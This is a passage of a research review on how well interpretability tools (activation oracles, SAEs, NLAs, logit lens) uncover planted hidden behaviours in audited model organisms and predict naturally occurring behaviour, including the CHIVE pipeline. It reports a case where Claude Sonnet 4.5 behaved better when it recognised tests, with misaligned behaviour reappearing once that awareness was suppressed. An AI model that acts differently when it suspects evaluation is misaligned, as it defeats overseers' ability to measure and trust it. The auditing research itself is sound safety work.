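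The agent makes ten guesses and wins if any one of them is right, so it isn't penalised for nine false but convincing explanations. Somebody auditing a real model would have to decide which of the ten to believe. An agent that always guessed "flattery" would also win every game against the flattering models without learning anything about them. Giving the agent some copies of Llama with nothing planted in them would show how often it reports a behaviour that isn't there. However, Llama has quirks of its own, so the agent could be marked wrong for reporting a real one.

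The planted behaviour may also be weaker than the label suggests, and if it hardly ever appears, an investigator's failure to find it doesn't show that the tool is bad. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models from a smaller set based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than ordinary Qwen did. Seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results are more reliable, because they confirmed that every Llama model showed its behaviour more than ordinary Llama did.

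Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench can't isolate what a white-box tool adds, because it doesn't control what the models reveal about themselves or limit the number of questions. They are right, but the comparison is still useful for choosing a tool. An auditor wants to know which tool uncovers the most hidden behaviour, even if it does so by getting the model to disclose it.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

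All of these models learned their behaviour from a small amount of very concentrated training at the end. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that such narrow training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that comparing these activations with the original model's can reveal what the training was about. A tool that picks up this difference may be detecting the recent training more than the behaviour. A behaviour that emerged from ordinary training might leave quite different or fainter traces.

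In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models with about a billion parameters each: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They used up to seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until all the versions showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should therefore come from how they had planted it.

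The training method made a large difference to how easily the quirk could be found. In the most realistic method, Szablewski and colleagues rebuilt a stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into the data. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles or steering. The researchers also trained new models on replies written by the first set of models with quirks. On average, an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the new models, compared with 41.1% in the first set. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the first set's training data had an unnatural style that made the quirk easy to spot, and that the new models were never exposed to that style.

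Mixing unrelated text into the training data, a popular remedy, didn't reliably help. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made no real difference in four. The ranking of training methods by difficulty also changed between quirks, and sometimes between the two base models. So we can't correct a tool's score on one kind of planted model for realism by subtracting a standard amount.

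#### Artificial models can also be harder

Narrow training can damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of Pando's car models that gave no explanations. A language model could tell the car models' written mathematical reasoning from the original Gemma's about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. The car models had also become worse at general chat. Wang, Bau and Wallace then retrained all 80 on the same rules using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which did much less damage.

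The logit lens tended to improve most on the retrained models whose general abilities recovered most. One model's rule used brand, price and number of seats. Before retraining, the logit lens had led the investigator to a rule about price alone, with 56% accuracy. After retraining, "BMW" appeared near the top of the tool's output in most cases where the model rejected a BMW. The investigator then usually found that both brand and price mattered, and accuracy rose to 76%. The logit lens may therefore have done badly in Pando partly because of how Zhong and colleagues trained the models. However, the link between recovery and improvement is only a correlation across 80 small models, and it held much less clearly for the other tools.

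Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that Pando's rules are simpler than their number of fields suggests. The answers at the ends of each tree are random, so two branches can end in the same answer, which makes the field that separates them irrelevant. Half of the two-field rules they examined depended on only one field. Accuracy can also vary a lot between runs. With relevance patching, it ranged from 47% to 87% across five runs on one model, so a single run is very weak evidence of how well a tool works.

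#### What a failure on a planted behaviour is worth

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are artificial, but argue that this makes the negative results more worrying, because a tool that can't find a simple rule with clearly labelled fields is unlikely to find something subtle in a real model. The argument is persuasive for SAEs and circuit tracing as an agent would use them today. But it depends on planted behaviour being easier to find than behaviour in real models in every relevant respect, and the damaged car models show that it isn't always.

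A tool's success on these models is weaker evidence about how it will perform on real models than its failure is. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, and the developer of a real model often has no such version. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also found that tools that had helped in auditing games did not help with behaviour that nobody had planted.

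Better planted models would narrow the gap. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging the trained model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

They tried this on a model they had trained to recommend more aggressive treatment for young patients. As they lowered $q$ from 1, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered. The planted bias was just as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, and did not fall below their minimum until $q = 0.6$.

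A company that wants to know whether an NLA would expose an unwanted habit in its customer-email model could plant several such habits in test models, each by more than one training method and at the same strength. It should include some models with no planted habit, and give investigators without the NLA the same time and number of questions as those with it. If the NLA helps only with models trained on documents about the habit, the company has learned little about whether the NLA would expose habits its model might have picked up from real emails.

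## Testing whether explanations predict naturally occurring behaviour

When a model picks up a habit by itself from real emails, researchers have no known correct explanation to compare theirs against. They can still test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do on a changed input, and then running the model on that input. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone make these predictions. Researchers can measure it without knowing the true mechanism, because they can check each prediction against the model's output.

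### Predicting answers to changed questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers predict their answers to related questions. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. The explanation was sensible but misleading, because a reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and it said the opposite.

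To turn such cases into a score, a language model wrote new questions related to each explanation. People then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and Chen and colleagues discarded the questions with no implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right]$$

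Here $C$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader expects and $o(x')$ is the model's answer. A second score, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model's answers match on five, precision is 83%, but generality is low if all six questions are about bacon.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on tasks with two possible answers. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, so precision can be used to detect bad explanations. It did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make them more accurate.

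A reader might also have predicted 80% of the answers without any explanation, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collects predictions before and after the reader sees the explanation. Only the gain is evidence for the explanation, just as a probe's accuracy means little unless compared with the accuracy on random networks.

A reader can't predict the exact wording of a longer answer from an explanation, so the prediction has to be about some property of the answer that a judge can check. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains that a news summary should include the key event. From this, a reader can infer that a summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony.

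Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness, but they measure faithfulness by whether an explanation predicts outputs. This is a weaker standard than whether it describes the computation accurately. Two programs can add numbers by different methods and always get the same sum, so a description of one perfectly predicts the other's outputs.

### How CHIVE finds and tests behaviour

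Most earlier tests of this kind planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer to a multiple-choice question. CHIVE, which Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use instead. The name stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and the pipeline has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
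2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question that can identify the behaviour in a single answer, and this question never changes afterwards.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the yes/no question to every answer.
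4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues keep only the investigations with high scores.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain animation code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

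Other edits narrowed down the cause. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was about 57%. Showing Gemma the function without the surrounding code left the rate at about 93%, so the animation code was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did lowered it only to about 73%. Gemma had usually done the arithmetic correctly, and the agent concluded that names suggesting the ends of a range overrode the result.

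Karvonen and colleagues take the right answers only from the measured results, not from that conclusion, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points." A claim counts as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it shifted the rate by at most 15. They discard edits with shifts in between.

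The gap makes sampling noise less likely to cause a wrong label. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a measured shift of 30 points could easily come from a real shift of 15 or 45. The false claims are also hard to dismiss at a glance, because the agent had selected each of those edits as promising enough to try.

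### No gain from three tools

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations (an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE), calling it up to five times. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

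| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Opus also gained nothing from the tools on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, but none of these changes helped.

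The tools changed some of the predictor's answers, but made them worse about as often as better. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch, a video site, set for themselves, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had recognized that the name appeared only in that default.

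Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims, meaning those where the edit changed the behaviour. The NLA's output contained an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of them (0.6%). The descriptions usually covered both the feature and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to predictions made from the conversation alone improved the score by just 0.001.

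In auditing games, a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was visible in the code. Predicting the mistake required identifying which of the many things in the conversation mattered, and a list of what the activations contained wasn't enough to do that.

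Explanations can also make predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using the agent's reports as examples. The trained models' explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They improved the predictions of weak language models, but strong ones predicted better from the conversation alone.

### What the null result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues excluded every tool that changes the prompt or the activations, because such a tool could run the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The finding is therefore not evidence against patching, ablation or steering. It also doesn't cover tools that trace circuits or analyse weights, which might be better at showing how a cue leads to a behaviour.

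Nobody knows how high a score is possible without running the edit, but one of the training experiments suggests that there may not be much room above 0.81. After training on almost 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted new ones about as well as Opus did from the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as Qwen after training on the same claims about Qwen, so Qwen showed no sign of using private knowledge of itself. If Opus was already near the ceiling, the test could not have shown a large benefit from any tool. There was at least a little room for improvement, though, because the trained Qwen slightly outperformed Opus when Karvonen and colleagues included the claims with vaguer causes.

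A more obvious objection is that anyone with access to the model could run the edit and wouldn't need a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but defend the test as a substitute for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because of an unstated inference that the prompt might be a test. There is little reason to trust a tool on those questions if it can't identify causes in easier cases. The argument is reasonable, but the easier cases may not be representative, because the pipeline selects behaviour with a cause in the prompt, where a careful reader can find it. Reading activations might add more when the cause lies in the training data or in something the model never writes down.

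Defenders of NLAs often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the one where Claude answered an English message in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The descriptions may have helped the models somewhat, because they came from people who already knew the cause. Still, the hard part in these cases was evidently choosing between hypotheses, which is what CHIVE tests.

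### Comparisons with simpler methods

The CHIVE result follows a series of disappointing results on practical tasks, most of them with SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 datasets, including one for recognising front-page headlines. An SAE should help, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

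Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary kinds of classifier and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE-based classifiers to the choice and checked whether results on separate test data improved. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score, which may be due to luck. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without SAEs. Adding SAEs also gave no average gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. For mislabelled training data, and for test data that differed from the training data, the researchers compared a single SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average.

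*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says, "We were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs." Several early results had favoured SAEs until the team looked harder for a good alternative.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect prompts with a harmful purpose, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. They tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and about 20 features could fit it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. A linear probe also did worse when given only the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE had probably discarded some relevant information.

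The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, which a probe could have exploited. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probes benefited too. They still decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

#### Later evidence

SAEs also did badly in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that measures how well a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the SAE features used in the benchmark were badly chosen. They matched features to the tags people had put on forum posts, dropped features with little influence on the output, and set the strength of the edit separately for each remaining feature. SAEs then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a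 form of retraining that takes little compute, but remained below prompting.

This is good evidence that poor labels caused part of the earlier failure. It doesn't show that SAEs are as good as LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and so tested SAEs on concepts that suited them. Their method also needs labelled data, and avoiding that need is the main attraction of an SAE.

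Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies up to this autumn and found that no method was best overall. One benchmark tested how well methods could make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the average difference in raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same calculation on SAE features. But the two methods were applied at different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Another study used an SAE to remove information about language from text embeddings, which made searches across languages more accurate.

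Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. One study reported that SAE classifiers beat a baseline that used only the activation at the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baseline classifiers information from all the tokens, much of a similar advantage disappeared. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) made a similar comparison on eight datasets, and SAE features again never beat the raw activations, but the paper has a corrigendum on this experiment, so this result is weaker evidence.

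Simple methods that use a model's internals can still be valuable. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The edit may have had side effects, so the 8% may not accurately measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

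The evidence so far suggests that when researchers know what they are looking for and can collect examples of it, a probe or a prompt usually does at least as well as an SAE and takes fewer resources. SAEs seem more useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as the formatting differences in Smith and colleagues' data.

### Truth or usefulness

Whether these results count against interpretability depends on what an explanation is for. Realists want to know the algorithm the network actually runs, while pragmatists will accept any account that lets them predict and control the network.

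Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist view. They argue that a network that works on new data must have learned some structure, and that its internal steps already amount to an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

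- It is about the network itself, and not about a larger system with tools or a memory.
- It refers to things that exist in the network, rather than to convenient fictions.
- It gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

The agent's account of `randomNum` fails the third condition because it identifies which words in the prompt cause the mistake but not the steps in between. Karvonen and colleagues say they are not trying to explain internal computation.

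Since nobody can compare an explanation with the true one directly, realists need other signs of truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects them from the philosophy of science. A good explanation fits the existing data, predicts new data, is simple, and accounts for several observations together. It should also be hard to vary, which means that no small change to it would raise

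$$\log P(\mathbf{x}\mid E) - k(E)$$

where $P(\mathbf{x}\mid E)$ is the probability that the explanation $E$ gives to the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. The account of Gemma's mistake does well by this standard. Replacing "the parameter names" with "the surrounding code" would ruin it, because the mistake persisted without that code. "Gemma is careless with code" would be easy to vary, since it fits almost any pattern of errors.

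These signs don't always identify a single explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and even the tiny XOR network had several equally simple ones. Smith and colleagues doubt that a network contains a set of "true concepts" at all.

Both sides of the dispute value success on practical tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as one kind of successful prediction, and so as a sign that the explanation is true. Google DeepMind treats it as the measure of progress, and thinks even attempts to reverse-engineer a whole network should be judged by it. On tasks that stand in for the real goal, they advise trying the simplest methods first and building more complicated ones only when those fail. Such a task can itself be about understanding. One of their examples is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour,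 which is nearly the same as the task in CHIVE.

#### Useful but false

Suppose feature 4112 in the customer-email model tracks the risk of cancellation, but the researcher has labelled it "anger". The label still predicts most apologies and the edit still reduces them, so a pragmatist could reasonably keep using both. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can remain useful for control after its mechanistic interpretation has failed.

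The realist objects that the label will stop working without warning. If the company introduces a contract that can't be cancelled, customers may be as angry as before but get no apology. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, compares such methods to fixing software by switching settings until the problem goes away. Someone who doesn't know why the fix works can't tell which later change will break it.

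Google DeepMind's answer is to keep testing the method in new conditions and to look for ways the chosen task could differ from the real goal. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now", which would do perfectly on a badly designed test but miss any real deception. This is a good answer as long as somebody thinks of the right conditions to test. In the customer-email case, a person who already suspected that the label was wrong would be much more likely to think of them.

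#### True but unhelpful

The complete list of a network's weights reproduces its behaviour exactly, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can predict anything by reading it. Pragmatists would say the same of an accurate circuit with 5,000 connections. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't count the weights as a good explanation either, because an explanation has to compress what it describes into a form that people can understand. How much detail it should keep depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Someone who needs a guarantee about a dangerous system needs more precision than someone who wants to adjust a system's tone. Realist and pragmatist views are therefore closer than they seem, since usefulness helps to decide which true explanation is best.

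Researchers still disagree about how long to wait for interpretability work to prove useful. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted what Newton's or Darwin's work would be good for, so a demand for results within ten years would have ruled it out. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that fully understanding a small model could help researchers build a larger one they also understand. It reports some progress with specially trained models, whose circuits are far smaller than GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects. But it also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding devised so far. In a comment on the essay, a critic replies that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that self-repair makes even approximate explanations hard to trust.

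The CHIVE result is awkward for both pragmatists and realists. Pragmatists want interpretability tools to improve prediction, and the three tools didn't. The NLA's output almost never connected a cause to its effect, which is the least that realists ask of an explanation. Realists can fairly reply that reading activations was never supposed to reveal a whole mechanism. They can test this view, because a method that does recover the mechanism should let a predictor beat 0.81 on the same claims, unless that score is already close to the limit.
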